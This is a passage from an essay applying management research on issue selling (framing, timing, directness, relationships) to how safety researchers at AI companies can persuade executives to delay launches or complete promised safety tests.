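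The environmental staff used framing more as the company developed official goals and a formal team. Official backing could get them into a project, but the engineers still had to understand what was at stake. A safety researcher who can cite her company's framework may likewise have to explain why a particular test matters.

*Developing Issue-Selling Effectiveness over Time* (2007) covers six years of the group's work. Howard-Grenville found that the group's pattern of moves changed significantly over that period. She explains that the group gradually accumulated assets, such as data, allies and credibility, and adjusted its moves based on how earlier attempts had gone.

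She calls the process "resourcing". In her account, data or allies become useful to sellers only when they are used in a way that fits the listener's schemas, meaning the assumptions by which he recognises a problem and decides what to do about it. If EnviroTech measures the emissions from a new machine and files the figures in a compliance report, the process engineers may never think about them. If it presents the same figures next to cost and reliability, as engineers normally compare machines, the engineers can treat emissions as one more factor in choosing a machine, and the figures prompt them to act. The project then leaves EnviroTech with better data and a better reputation, which it can use in the next one.

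All three early projects failed and three of the four later ones succeeded, which fits this account. But learning may not be the only reason. In 1996, between the two groups of projects, EnviroTech became a formal team and a new council took over environmental decisions. The council's members came from several departments, an EnviroTech manager chaired it, and it had considerable freedom to decide. Some of the later projects may also have been easier. One produced a decision-making tool, and another dealt with an emission that was ugly but not toxic. Capturer, the only late failure, was an attempt to rescue an older project that had already gone badly.

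Participants at Chipco called a project a success if they thought the company had made an appropriate decision and carried it out properly, even if that decision was not to adopt a cleaner technology. A safety researcher who wants the company to delay a release would probably not count a well-run decision to go ahead as a success. Even in 1998, one EnviroTech manager said "most of what we do are still tack-on solutions", meaning that his team was still mostly adding fixes to processes others had already designed.

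The study gives new safety teams some reason to persist after early defeats. It is less useful to a researcher who needs an answer before a launch in two weeks, because she cannot spend years building credibility. She may have to rely on colleagues who already have it, and research on raising concerns jointly covers that possibility.

### Whether to bring a solution

Sellers are often told never to bring the boss a problem without a solution. Susan Ashford and James Detert gave managers a version of this advice in a 2015 *Harvard Business Review* article. The University of Michigan's *Seven steps to selling your idea to the boss* lists their recommendations, which are that sellers should tailor the pitch to the listener, frame the issue as part of the organisation's bigger picture, manage their own emotions and the listener's, get the timing right, involve others, follow the organisation's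 norms for presenting data, and suggest specific fixes for any problem they raise.

Most of these recommendations follow from the hospital study. Tailoring a pitch takes relational and strategic knowledge, and following norms takes normative knowledge. Some of the recommendations are hard to apply to safety concerns. For example, Ashford and Detert advise presenting an issue as an opportunity instead of a response to a threat, which is difficult when the issue is that a model might help someone build a weapon. Studies of timing and experiments on wording test two of the others more directly.

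Ashford said their research found that managers who use these tactics have more success than those who don't. This finding covers all seven tactics together, so it doesn't show how much suggesting a solution contributes. Managers who use all seven are also probably better connected and more experienced than those who use none, which might be why they succeed more often.

Alt and Craig give more specific support for the advice. Citing earlier research, including Howard-Grenville's, they write that many attempts by employees to promote social causes inside profit-focused companies fail for lack of a viable solution. Their own paper is theoretical. They also criticize earlier researchers for treating how sellers talk about an issue and how they devise a solution as the same thing, although a seller could describe a danger well and have no workable solution to propose.

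Offering a solution would help because a problem without one takes up a lot of a leader's time. A proposal to delay a release by ten days and rerun two tests, for example, gives an executive something to approve or reject. It also shows that the middle manager has thought about the costs, which makes it harder to dismiss her as a complainer.

The main objection is that the advice silences people who can see a danger but don't know how to fix it. Detert and Edmondson had earlier linked silence to the belief that speaking up is safe only with solid data or a complete solution, and Detert's later advice could reinforce that belief.

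These two positions are compatible because they answer different questions. Ashford and Detert were advising managers who had already decided to sell an issue, and those managers may well do better with a fix in hand. Detert and Edmondson were asking why people never speak at all. If an executive turns Ashford and Detert's advice into a rule that staff must bring solutions instead of problems, he may receive better proposals but stop hearing about the problems that nobody knows how to solve. In safety work, those may be the most important ones. Testers are often good at finding what a model can do but have no particular expertise in preventing it, just as a nurse who notices a pattern of wrong doses may not know how to redesign the pharmacy's software.

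Government Executive's *4 Ways to Get Your Ideas Implemented* (2014) warns that proposing a solution and trying to persuade others to accept it can quickly become political, and recommends sharing a thoroughly worked-out problem first. If a tester proposes delaying a launch, for instance, the product team may fight the delay and never discuss the test results. The article presents this advice as part of what Brookings Executive Education teaches, but gives no data to support it. It does identify a drawback of involving others. Consulting colleagues until they accept an idea gives opponents time to organise, and every change to the proposal can lead to another round of consultation, with no natural end.

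This evidence doesn't show whether proposing a solution makes leaders more likely to act. Easy problems are more likely to come with solutions, and leaders are more likely to approve action on them, so solutions would be linked with success in sellers' accounts even if proposing one had no effect. To find out, researchers would have to compare leaders' responses to the same problem with and without a proposed solution.

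A worried employee who lacks a complete solution can still propose a next step, such as asking a specialist to look at the results before Friday. Sometimes a safety framework already contains the solution. If the company promised to run a test and did not, the obvious proposal is to run it. The advice to bring a solution is most harmful when nobody foresaw the danger and no one yet knows what to do, because the employee then has neither a fix nor a promise to point to.

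### How far to trust sellers' recollections

Most of this research relies on sellers' own accounts of how they sold an issue, given after they knew the outcome. People tend to credit their own skill when things go well and blame circumstances when they don't, so a manager may remember careful preparation before a success and a stubborn boss before a failure. She also rarely sees why a leader agreed. He may have just read a similar warning from a regulator. When a researcher asks about her attempts to sell issues, she may not remember those she dropped after one discouraging conversation.

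For *The Construction of A Strategic Issue*, Vacquier, Garreau and Dameron (2024) interviewed 42 middle managers in nine sectors, from farming and food to energy, health and consulting. They found that selling an issue was less solitary and less planned than earlier researchers had assumed. Managers first tried out fragments of the story informally with people they were close to, and worked out in these conversations why the issue mattered strategically. They turned the fragments into a coherent story by linking the issue to other people's interests, framing it as strategic, and illustrating it. They then presented the story to a decision-maker, often in a formal setting such as a management committee.

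This gives informal talk among colleagues a use beyond venting. The group chats in which AI company employees share their worries resemble the first phase that Vacquier and colleagues describe, but those worries reach a decision-maker only if someone turns them into a case and presents it.

Vacquier and colleagues interviewed managers after the event because an issue can take years to sell, and researchers cannot know beforehand which corridor conversation will become a strategic proposal. This let them study whole episodes whose outcomes they already knew, but they heard about decision-makers' reactions only from the sellers. Master's students conducted the interviews, which lasted between 40 and 90 minutes, as part of a research methods course.

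Howard-Grenville had stronger evidence on this point. She observed some projects herself, checked people's memories of older ones against documents from the time, and asked participants to read her case studies. She also asked both sides whether each project had succeeded. But she studied only one company, and she was an intern in EnviroTech, the group whose efforts she was analysing.

Another way to avoid relying on sellers' own accounts is to ask their supervisors. *Observed Issue Selling* surveyed 191 pairs of employees and supervisors and used the supervisors' observations to measure how much each employee sold issues. Employees who had role models for issue selling were more willing to sell issues themselves. This willingness was associated with actual issue selling when employees felt included in decisions. A safety researcher who admires a colleague for getting a launch delayed might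 therefore be willing to follow her example, yet do nothing because the researcher has no part in launch decisions. The paper recommends that managers let employees see others selling issues and include them more in decision-making.

Using supervisors' ratings avoids the risk that employees will exaggerate their own efforts, though supervisors may not see every attempt to sell an issue, including attempts to go over their heads. The ratings measure whether people sell issues but don't show which moves persuade leaders to act. This kind of survey also cannot prove that having role models or being included in decisions causes people to sell issues. Managers may, for example, start including employees in decisions because they already raise issues well.

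The advice to prepare, learn how decisions are made and find allies is still sensible, since it comes from people with long experience of their own organisations and takes little effort to follow. But their accounts cannot show how different approaches to the same issue compare. Experiments on wording can, but they test a single short message, whereas EnviroTech's campaign lasted for years.

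## Framing a concern as cost, duty or a promise already made

Researchers can compare ways of presenting an issue by showing people the same proposal with different arguments, or by asking many employees how they argued and their managers what came of it. Most of this research is about environmental and social issues. These resemble safety concerns in one important way, since acting on either often means spending a company's money for the sake of people outside it.

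### Threats and opportunities

In a 1987 paper, Jane Dutton and Susan Jackson argued that executives make sense of a new issue by categorizing it, most often as a threat or an opportunity. They expect gains from an opportunity and feel some control over it, whereas they expect losses from a threat and may be unable to prevent them. They then use the category to fill in what they don't know, so an executive who has classed an odd test result as a threat may later remember it as worse than it was.

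Dutton and Jackson predicted that executives would respond to threats with larger changes inside the organisation, and to opportunities with smaller changes directed outside it. If they were right, a safety researcher has some reason to present a concern as a threat, since another round of tests or a later launch is a change inside the company. But their paper was theoretical, and Ashford and Detert later advised managers to present issues as opportunities. Both could be right, since a leader may be happier to hear about an opportunity and still do less about it.

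A researcher can sometimes honestly describe a safety measure as an opportunity, for example by pointing out that hospitals may be more willing to buy a model that has passed a demanding test. Honestly describing the danger itself as an opportunity is much harder.

### How each frame might move a leader

Presenting a concern as a cost appeals to what a leader already has to answer for, such as budgets, schedules and sales. The leader can compare the request with others and doesn't need to share the employee's values. A researcher might say that a week of testing now is cheaper than withdrawing a faulty model later. Presenting the concern as an opportunity works the same way, with a gain in place of an avoided loss.

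The duty frame appeals to right and wrong. The researcher says that people could be hurt and that the company has no right to expose them to the danger. This is often her real reason for speaking, and it explains why the issue matters even if ignoring it would be profitable. But a leader may think morality is a private matter, or feel that she is calling him a bad person.

With the promise frame, the researcher points to something the company has already said, such as its values, its mission or a published commitment. A leader who disagrees with her about how dangerous a model is can still agree that the company should run a test it promised to run. He may also want to avoid looking inconsistent. The frame depends on the company having said something specific enough to be held to, and on the company still meaning it.

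A single message can frame a concern as a cost, a duty and a promise already made. Researchers have mostly compared cost with duty, and the best evidence on promises comes from work on employees who tie a moral argument to their company's own values.

### When moral language works

Mayer, Ashford and colleagues (2019), in *The money or the morals?*, compared economic and moral language in three surveys and an experiment. They counted an employee's attempt to win support for a social issue, such as protecting the environment or reducing poverty, as successful if a manager put time, money, resources and attention into it. The American Psychological Association described the four studies in a press release, *Advocating for social issues at work more likely to succeed linking morality* (2019).

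| Study | Participants | Who judged the result | Most effective argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 141 working adults | The employees themselves | Moral, tied to the organisation's values |
| Survey of pairs | 88 employees and their managers | The managers | Moral, tied to the organisation's values |
| Experiment | 170 adults imagining they were supervisors | The participants | Economic |
| Survey of pairs | 305 employees and their managers | The managers | Moral, tied to the organisation's values |

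In the first survey, employees recalled a time when they spoke to management about a social issue, and reported how much they argued, for example, that acting was "morally right" or that it fitted the organisation's values. Almost half had raised such an issue. If the others had nothing to report, the result comes from about 70 people judging their own success.

The second survey removed some of that weakness by asking managers how persuasive the employee had been and whether the organisation had acted. Moral arguments that employees connected to the company's mission again did best, ahead of economic arguments and moral arguments that didn't fit the company's values. Mayer suggested that a moral argument with no link to the company's values might backfire by drawing attention to how little the issue has to do with the company's main business. Rice Business' *How To Get Company Buy In For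 Your Cause* gives the example of a campaign for clean drinking water, which is easier to sell to managers at a water utility than at a paper mill.

The final survey tested whether moral arguments work by inspiring managers to do good or by making them feel obliged. The results supported obligation. Managers expected to feel guiltier about not helping when the moral argument fitted the company's values, and those who expected to feel guilty put more into the issue. This is encouraging for the promise frame, because a promise is already an obligation and the seller only has to remind the leader of it.

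The press release reports which arguments did better but not by how much. Mayer's (2016) conference slides, *Does the Moral Case Work at Work?*, plot the results on an axis running from 5 to 6, which suggests that the differences were smaller than one point on the rating scale. In his summary, the business case had no effect, the moral case had a positive effect only "sometimes", and a moral case that fitted the mission was the most persuasive.

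### Why the one experiment disagrees

The experiment complicates this evidence. Participants imagined running part of a manufacturing company where an employee had suggested a green technology. They read business and moral arguments for it, and rated the employee as more persuasive with the business argument than with the moral one.

Mayer thought that participants might have answered according to how they believe managers ought to decide, with profit in mind, whereas managers facing a real colleague respond differently. This is plausible, since participants had no real employee to feel guilty about disappointing. But the experiment was also the only one of the four studies in which researchers controlled the argument. In the surveys, employees chose their own. People may be more willing to talk about morality to a boss who already cares about the issue, and such a boss would have been more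 generous whatever they said. Employees whose requests succeeded may also remember them as fitting the company's values better than they seemed to at the time.

Mayer and colleagues count the experiment as support for their hypothesis, even though the economic argument came out ahead. Both can be true only if participants still found a moral argument more persuasive when it fitted the company's values. Overall, the evidence supports moral language that fits the company's values, but it does not justify telling employees to avoid economic arguments.

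The kind of request also matters. According to Rice Business, employees in the first survey had raised issues such as local charity, disaster relief, and gender and race in the workplace. A manager can often approve a donation without disrupting anyone's plans, but delaying a product affects the company's revenue and the work of several departments. A manager who feels guilty enough to approve a donation may still refuse to delay a launch.

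Which frame works also depends on the listener. Mayer's slides also summarise three studies of how a company's stated reason for valuing diversity affected managers' hiring. The business reason worked better with white men, and the moral reason worked better with women and members of minorities. These managers were reading a company statement rather than hearing from a subordinate, but the result suggests that no single frame will suit every executive.

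Moral reminders can affect a superior even without an argument. In five laboratory studies and a survey of an organisation, Desai and Kouchaki (2017, *Moral Symbols*) found that superiors were less likely to ask subordinates to do something unethical when those subordinates displayed moral symbols. This suggests that people in charge are not indifferent to morality at work, but it is not evidence that a moral argument can persuade a leader to change company policy.

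### Why sellers hide their moral reasons

Employees seldom use moral language, which is surprising if it can work. Scott Sonenshein's 2006 paper, *Crafting Social Issues at Work*, found that sellers disguise their personal reasons for raising an issue. Vacquier and colleagues explain that they do this to avoid being accused of promoting the issue for their own benefit. An employee who cares about a river may therefore talk to her boss about the cost of waste treatment. Mayer's slides include this finding alongside older research on "moral muteness", managers' tendency to avoid moral talk when trying to influence their staff.

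Some chief executives also make a business case for a moral concern. In 2015 Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, cancelled its events in Indiana over a religious freedom law. He said he had deliberately made a business case because "I'm not a pastor or politician or a civil-rights leader". If someone that powerful feels he needs an economic reason, a junior employee is likely to feel that need more strongly.

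Sellers may be misjudging their audience. In *The business case for sustainability*, Schifeling and Etzion (2024) suggest that people tend to overestimate how much others care about the business case. They cite experimental evidence from Rode and colleagues (2021) that business-case arguments can backfire when used to persuade business professionals to adopt sustainable practices. This partly offsets the experiment in which economic language was more effective. Everyone in a meeting might privately be ready to delay a launch on moral grounds but say only that the delay would be expensive, because that seems to be the kind of reason the others accept.

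But sellers may know things about their bosses that surveys miss. In *Individual Environmental Initiative*, Andersson and Bateman (2000) compared successful and unsuccessful attempts by 132 people to champion environmental issues in American businesses. The successful champions watched more closely for environmental developments, used particular framings and styles of presentation, and drew on several tactics for influencing people. A reader's notes on the study, published on the blog Corporate Sustainability and Beyond (2013), list the framing choices as whether the issue is presented as an opportunity or a threat, how urgent it is, and how wide an area it affects.

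Schifeling and Etzion cite Andersson and Bateman's study to support the view that sellers do well when they fit their arguments to management's priorities. In a company focused mainly on money, that means business language. But Andersson and Bateman also found that some tactics' success depended on how strongly environmental values were part of the company's identity. Mayer and colleagues found something similar about moral language, so the two studies disagree less than they first seem to. Both suggest that sellers should find out what the company takes seriously before choosing their words. Andersson and Bateman's champions had volunteered, though, so the study may have missed people who tried once and gave up.

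Some advocates learn to change their argument to suit their audience. Rice Business describes one who talked about climate change differently with different coworkers so that they could see the benefits to them. *Working the net*, a comparative case study, found that insider activists used both the moral argument that the world has to change and the business argument that the company has to manage its risks. This can be honest. A researcher who believes that a release would be both wrong and expensive can mention either reason, as long as she doesn't invent a cost or deny her real reason when someone asks.

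### Matching the frame to the objection

Anthony Lockhart and Peter Heslin recommend working out why leaders are resisting before choosing an argument. They distinguish three sources of resistance, according to the summary of their advice in UNSW Business School's *Why good sustainability proposals die in the boardroom*.

- Leaders may give more weight to a cost they will pay now than to a larger benefit later. Lockhart and Heslin suggest putting a figure on the cost of delay and starting with a small pilot that shows results quickly.
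- Leaders may feel that the proposal is political, or at odds with the kind of company they run. The seller should then connect it to something the company already prides itself on, such as reliability, and have someone whom senior leaders trust present it.
- Leaders may accept that there is a problem but find reasons why dealing with it is not up to them. The seller should then describe the consequences plainly and ask for a named person to own the decision.

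The third kind of resistance includes the argument that someone else will do it anyway. Lockhart and Heslin's example is Oliver Zipse, then chief executive of BMW, who defended making combustion engines by saying, "If you are not selling combustion engines anymore, someone else will." Anthropic made a similar argument when it dropped its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The argument is sometimes valid, because competitors can cancel out the benefit of a pause. But it is a much weaker reason for skipping a three-day test, and a researcher can ask which rival would gain what in those three days.

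Lockhart and Heslin based this advice on research into cognitive bias, identity and the ways people excuse their own conduct. The synthesis is reasonable, but the advice still needs testing. It also depends on the seller being able to tell one kind of resistance from another, and an executive who objects to the cost may be hiding a different objection.

### The case against business framing

The main objection to arguing from cost is that the seller accepts cost as the criterion. Suppose a researcher persuades her director to keep a safety test because it takes only two days and avoids bad publicity. A year later the test takes three weeks, a competitor is about to launch, and customers have stopped asking about safety. By her own argument, the director can now drop the test. Schifeling and Etzion make this point about environmental projects, where a recession or falling sales may undermine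 a convincing business case and make it rational to abandon the project.

Critics also object that people who oppose a change can demand a business case because they know nobody could produce one, especially when the benefits are hard to price. The benefits of preventing an AI catastrophe are particularly hard to price, since nobody knows the probability that a particular model will help someone make a weapon, and a small change in the guess can reverse the result of the calculation. The business case also favours minor improvements over major ones. A company may install efficient lighting because it pays for itself but leave its products as they are. Arguing from money may also alienate the people it is meant to persuade, and employees who feel they have to justify their convictions in terms of profit may seem less authentic and struggle morally with doing so.

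Even a good business case may not lead to action. In 2009 the consulting firm McKinsey identified $1.2 trillion of profitable energy-saving measures that had not been carried out. Schifeling and Etzion point out that if profit were enough to make companies act, they would already have taken these measures.

A business case can include reputation, customer loyalty, regulation and the risk of disaster as well as immediate profit. Looking for one can make a seller more inventive, since she has to find a cheaper way of doing what she wants. A series of small successes can also build the experience and trust needed for something larger. EnviroTech's later projects at Chipco, for example, seemed to benefit from what the team had learned earlier. A seller who refuses on principle to discuss cost may not get the test she wants.

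The alternatives are not permanent either. Schifeling and Etzion argue that once a company has announced a public target, a project that helps to meet it may only need to be feasible, even if it makes little profit. But a company can withdraw its promise. They note that asset managers including JPMorgan, BlackRock, State Street and Pimco left Climate Action 100+, an investor coalition on climate change, under pressure from Republican politicians. However, UNSW Business School cites an analysis of 75 global firms in which only 13% had retreated from their sustainability commitments. Public promises seem to last fairly well in that field, though AI companies have rewritten theirs within a few years.

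The objection to arguing from cost is strongest for grave but unlikely dangers, where the figures will often favour going ahead. Cost arguments are easier to defend for small requests and questions about method. A researcher can argue from cost about how the company should meet an obligation without conceding that cost decides whether it should. She might say, "We have to run this test, and here is the cheapest way to do it."

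### How directly to put it

A seller also has to decide how bluntly to speak. She could say "We should delay the launch," or ask whether everyone is comfortable with the date. Lam, Lee and Sui (2019), in *Say It as It Is*, compared explicit suggestions with questions and hints. Managers may feel threatened when a subordinate challenges them openly, but they may also overlook or misunderstand a hint.

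Lam and colleagues ran one experiment and two workplace studies. In the two American studies, managers more often endorsed direct suggestions when the speaker was credible. In the third, in China, they did so when the speaker was polite. *Say what you need to say*, an earlier presentation of the research, reported that managers were more likely to endorse even a direct, impolite suggestion if they thought the speaker was credible. It is hard to say whether the American and Chinese results differ because of national culture or the particular workplaces.

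These findings are evidence against softening a serious concern until nobody recognises it. If a researcher asks "Are we happy with the biology tests?", a busy executive can say yes and move on, but if she says "We have not finished the biology tests," he at least knows what he is deciding. A new employee with no reputation may gain less from directness than a well-known specialist would. The studies were also about suggestions for change, and a manager may feel more threatened when told that he has approved a breach of the company's rules.

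Whiting and colleagues (2012) ran three laboratory experiments on how speaking up affects ratings of the speaker's performance as an employee. They varied the speaker's expertise and trustworthiness, whether the message was positive or negative and included a solution, and the circumstances in which the speaker raised it. The speaker, the message and the circumstances all had some effect on participants' ratings, through how much participants liked the speaker, whether they thought she meant well, and whether they found her comments constructive.

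Sellers' recollections lack this kind of controlled comparison, but the comparison measures performance ratings rather than whether leaders act. A researcher could earn a good rating for a pleasant warning that her boss ignores, or she could annoy him and get the launch delayed. If she thinks the release is dangerous, she should care more about the delay, though she will need some goodwill left for her next warning.

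### Relationships as well as arguments

Because credibility matters, much of the persuasion seems to happen before anyone chooses a frame. *Pitching for Social Change* (Wickert and de Bakker, 2018) studied corporate social responsibility managers, who try to win over colleagues unmoved by the moral side of their issues. These managers relied on building relationships with the people they needed to persuade.

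van Elteren (2022), in *Implementing Corporate Social Responsibility Through Social Issue Selling*, a master's thesis, summarises the three tactics that Wickert and de Bakker identified. The managers built up influence inside the company, brought colleagues closer to the issue, and adapted to the way those colleagues saw the world. The last of these is partly a matter of framing, so arguments still count. But a manager learns how someone sees the world by working with him, and he is more likely to listen to her if she has helped him before.

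A safety researcher could apply this by spending time with the product team before there is a dispute. She might help them plan a test schedule, find out which delays cause them the most trouble, and show them a failed test in person so that they don't only read about it in a report. When she later asks for an extra week, they will know she doesn't ask for one every time.

Wickert and de Bakker mainly studied how sellers understood their role and what they thought worked, so their study shares the weakness of other research that relies on sellers' accounts. Van Elteren interviewed the people being persuaded, at a Dutch construction wholesaler, and found that trust, communication, collaboration, empathy and inclusion helped or hindered a shared understanding of environmental issues. There, however, the board and a specialist department were persuading the managers below them. Trust probably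 matters at least as much to someone arguing upwards, who cannot give orders, but that is an inference.

### One safety concern in three frames

Suppose an AI company plans to release a model on Monday. Its safety framework says that before any release the company will run 100 tasks to see whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. The team has completed 60, and a researcher wants eight more days to do the rest. She writes to the executive in charge of the launch: "We have run 60 of the 100 biology tasks. I am asking you to move the launch by eight days so that we can finish." She could then add one of these reasons:

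- Cost: "If we find a problem after the launch, we will have to withdraw the model from customers who have already built on it. Eight days now would be much cheaper."
- Duty: "The 40 remaining tasks include the most dangerous ones. If the model is good at them and we release it anyway, people could die."
- Promise: "Our framework says we finish this test before any release. We published that, and people outside the company are relying on it."

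The executive can easily understand the cost version, and it resembles the kind of argument that did best in Mayer's experiment. But it encourages him to compare the costs. Eight days of lost sales are certain, while a withdrawal may seem unlikely, and if a competitor announces a launch for Tuesday, the argument may work against her. Mentioning California's fine of up to $1 million for a violation may not help either, since a delay could cost the company more. The cost version is most useful for answering an executive who has already objected to the expense.

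The duty version gives the real reason for the test, and it remains true if the competitor launches first. In the surveys, moral arguments on their own worked unreliably. That may matter less at a company that says it exists to develop AI safely, because its executives can hardly regard preventing a catastrophe as irrelevant to their business. The greater difficulty is that the executive has to accept her view of the danger before the test results are in. If he thinks she is exaggerating, she also risks becoming known as an alarmist, which many employees fear.

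The promise version comes closest to what worked in the surveys, since the employee argues that going ahead would contradict what the company says about itself. It also gives the executive a precise way to comply, without first having to decide how dangerous the model is. But the evidence is indirect, because the employees in those surveys appealed to values and missions rather than written commitments, and sought support for a good cause rather than a delay to a profitable product. An executive might also answer that the 60 tasks are enough to satisfy the clause, or that the company is about to revise it.

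The evidence therefore favours appealing to both the promise and duty. The researcher can quote the commitment, then explain in a sentence what the remaining 40 tasks are meant to catch. This ties a moral argument to the company's stated position, as the successful employees in the surveys did. It also gives the executive a reason to keep the rule if someone proposes rewriting it before Monday.

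## Choosing when to raise a concern

The researcher who wants eight more days of biology tests before a Monday launch could have made an easier request a month earlier, when her team was still planning the tests. She could have asked to start them sooner without moving the launch. But she might not have known then that the tests would overrun, and the executive might not have made time for a problem that did not exist yet.

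### How managers read the moment

Dutton, Ashford and colleagues (1997), in *Reading the wind*, ran two studies of what middle managers consider when deciding whether to sell an issue to top management. In the first, the signs of a good time that managers named most often were top managers' willingness to listen and a supportive culture. The signs of a bad time were fear of negative consequences, downsizing and uncertainty.

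The second study dealt with image risk, the danger that raising an issue will make the seller look bad. Managers thought a seller ran the most risk if she broke the organisation's norms for raising issues, left herself politically vulnerable, or had a distant relationship with top management.

Some of these conditions are temporary, while others hardly change. A manager may be wise to wait for a round of layoffs to end, because leaders who are deciding whom to dismiss have little attention for anything else. But she gains nothing by waiting for an unsupportive culture to improve. Uncertainty is a particularly poor reason for safety staff to wait, since there is nearly always some doubt about how dangerous a new model is.

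These signs help a manager guess how leaders will receive her, but they have nothing to do with the problem itself, such as how fast a valve is leaking.

The signs people look for also depend on the issue. In *Red Light, Green Light* (2002), Dutton and other colleagues found that female managers deciding whether to raise gender equity at work paid attention to the organisation's demographic patterns, the qualities of its top managers, and how exclusive its culture was. When the researchers varied these cues in an experiment, an exclusive culture had the strongest effect on willingness to raise the issue. Safety staff may react similarly if product teams treat them as outsiders, though gender equity and model testing are very different subjects.

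Both papers examine what sellers notice and whether they are willing to speak, but neither compares sellers who waited for a good moment with sellers who went ahead anyway. A manager who thinks the time is wrong may therefore judge the risk to herself correctly but still misjudge her chances of success.

### Keeping quiet until the time is right

Some employees hold a point back on purpose so that it will have more effect later. Parke, Tangirala and colleagues (2022), in *How strategic silence enables employee voice to be valued and rewarded*, call this strategic silence, and define it as intentionally withholding ideas or concerns that would be untimely. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *How Strategic Silence Helps Employees*, people who do it well consider three things:

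- Relevance: whether the point fits the listener's goals or the situation at hand.
- Readiness: whether they have enough data, a solution, or a clear enough idea of the problem.
- Responsiveness: whether the listener is too busy or in too bad a mood to take it in.

Parke and colleagues collected real examples of strategic silence, then ran two field surveys and a preregistered online experiment. Managers thought more highly of what employees said when those employees also held back untimely points, and gave them better performance evaluations and rewards. The surveys alone would be weak evidence that timing itself matters, because employees with good timing may simply be good at their jobs, but the experiment makes an effect of timing more likely.

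Parke and colleagues measured what managers thought of the employee and her contribution, not what happened to the problem. Parke told Knowledge at Wharton that they still had to find out whether strategic silence helps teams and organisations or delays solutions and costs the company more. He added that they had studied silence about tasks, not about social issues such as diversity. A complaint that the company is breaking its own safety framework falls between the two, since it concerns the work but also accuses someone.

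Even the person keeping quiet may not know whether her silence is strategic. An employee waiting for more data may have good reason to wait, or she may have absorbed the belief that it is only safe to speak with solid data, a belief that Detert and Edmondson linked to silence. She can check by asking herself what she is waiting for and when she expects to have it. If she cannot name the missing result or the date of the right meeting, she is probably putting off raising the concern.

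She may also discuss the problem with colleagues and come to feel that she has raised it. Parke is now studying this "voice leakage", in which employees talk about a problem to each other instead of to the managers who could fix it. Even well-judged silence worries people responsible for compliance. Sander (2022), in *Why Our Best Employees Don't Speak Up*, suggests that the traits companies value in their best employees may make those employees less likely to raise issues.

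Leaders can reduce the guesswork. Parke recommends that they check in with employees more often and talk openly about how to communicate different kinds of concerns. He also thinks managers need to be patient with poorly developed input, because people improve by learning what was wrong with it. For example, the head of a testing team could tell staff to report any unexplained result the same day and save suggestions about procedure for the monthly review.

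### When the danger will not wait

A hazard can get worse while the person who noticed it is still collecting data, whereas an idea such as a better way to schedule tests will usually be just as good next month.

*Applying a Lens of Temporality to Better Understand Voice About Unethical Behaviour* (Brooks, Richmond and Blenkinsopp, 2023) describes how scandals typically develop. The misconduct starts small and grows out of control. Many people have misgivings early on but say nothing, while managers ignore the few who speak up. If the managers had listened, they could have dealt with the problem while it was still fairly manageable. One of the paper's examples is Volkswagen, which fitted 11 million diesel vehicles with software that made them falsely appear to meet American emission standards. This went on from 2009 until the US Environmental Protection Agency served the company with a notice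 of violation. Until then, Volkswagen had called the discrepancies in its test results a "technical glitch".

Brooks and colleagues conclude that it is hardest to speak up about unethical behaviour when speaking up is most needed. They also argue that people have to keep raising a concern over time before the evidence for it builds up. Waiting until one is ready is therefore risky. At first the employee has little proof, and by the time she has plenty, more of her superiors have approved the conduct and would have to admit it. Their paper is theoretical, though, and famous scandals are a biased sample, because outsiders seldom hear about problems that managers fixed early or early warnings that turned out to be wrong.

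Whiting and colleagues studied timing experimentally in *Effects of message, source, and context on evaluations of employee voice behavior* (2012), varying both when an employee spoke and what she said. Rosen cites this research to support the view that a point is more useful to managers when employees raise it early in a project.

Warnings also seem to be most useful soon after a disruption. Maryland Smith (2021), the University of Maryland's business school, describes research by Li and Tangirala on how teams recover from sudden change. Warnings about problems (prohibitive voice) limited the damage immediately after the change by helping teams manage errors. Suggestions for improvement (promotive voice) helped later, when teams were ready to improve how they worked. If an AI company suddenly brings a launch forward by a month, its testers should probably report problems at once and save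 ideas for a better process until after the launch.

One reason to hesitate is that supervisors tend to react worse to prohibitive voice than to promotive voice. *Putting Out Burning Fires* (2025) starts from this finding and examines whether warnings may still lead supervisors to act by creating a sense of urgency. If so, a seller should say when the harm could happen, or when it will be too late to prevent it, rather than "We need to look at this at some point", which gives a manager no reason to look at it this week.

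Warnings raised just before a launch face further obstacles. Managers often fail to ask for input when they have little control or are focused on short-term disruptions, according to two experiments, with 160 students and 424 working adults, and two surveys of employees and their managers (Maryland Smith, 2019). A product manager whose superiors have already fixed the launch date is probably in both situations.

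People also find it hard to give up on something they chose themselves. The organisational psychologist Barry Staw tested this in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976) by asking business students to allocate a company's research money. When a division did badly, the students who had chosen to fund it gave it more money in the next round than students who had inherited the choice. A week before launch, the executive who approved an expensive training run may therefore be the worst person to tell that the model is unsafe.

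An employee can often raise a concern twice, so that she doesn't have to choose between speaking too early and speaking too late. She might first write, "The model did something odd in yesterday's test. I don't know yet whether it matters, but I will know more by Thursday." On Thursday she can make a full case or say that it was nothing. A false alarm probably damages her credibility much less if she described it as only a possibility from the start.

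She can also work out when her request will stop being easy to grant. Suppose the launch is on the 30th, the missing tests take eight days, and the committee that must approve them meets once a week. The tests have to start by the 22nd, and she may wait up to a week for a decision, so she should raise the matter by the 15th, even if she doesn't yet have all her evidence. After that, granting her request may mean delaying the launch.

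### What a concern can still change before a release

The same concern can require a small change early in a model's development and a large one later. This table shows a simplified timeline for an AI company with a safety framework.

| Stage | What a concern can still change | What makes leaders reluctant |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The training data, the list of planned tests and the time set aside for them | There is little evidence about this model yet |
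| Testing | Which tests to extend or repeat, who sees the results, whether staff may use the model | Early results are often ambiguous |
| Safeguard decision | Whether the model has reached a threshold, and which protections it needs | Strong protections can take a long time to build |
| Launch | The date, who gets access first, which features to hold back | The company has made promises to customers and spent the money |
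| After launch | Monitoring, new restrictions, withdrawal | Customers already rely on the model |

While a model is still training, a researcher can base her concerns on what happened in the last release. If the biology tests took twelve days last time and the new schedule allows four, she can object without knowing anything about the new model. This is a good time to raise problems with the schedule, because they are easy to fix now and may be very hard to fix later.

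Testing produces the first direct evidence, but the stages overlap. Developers often keep training a model while testers examine an earlier version, so a researcher may need to ask whether a reassuring result still applies. Even before launch, a thief could steal the model's weights or the model could misbehave on the company's own computers. OpenAI says it reviews safety before internal use as well as before release. At a company that does this, a concern about internal use should reach the earlier review.

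A well-supported concern can probably change the most at the safeguard decision, because the framework ties the company's obligations to whether the model has reached a threshold. Deadlines can depend on the same judgement, as in Anthropic's 30-day rule, so a researcher has to raise her concern while her colleagues are still deciding how to classify the model.

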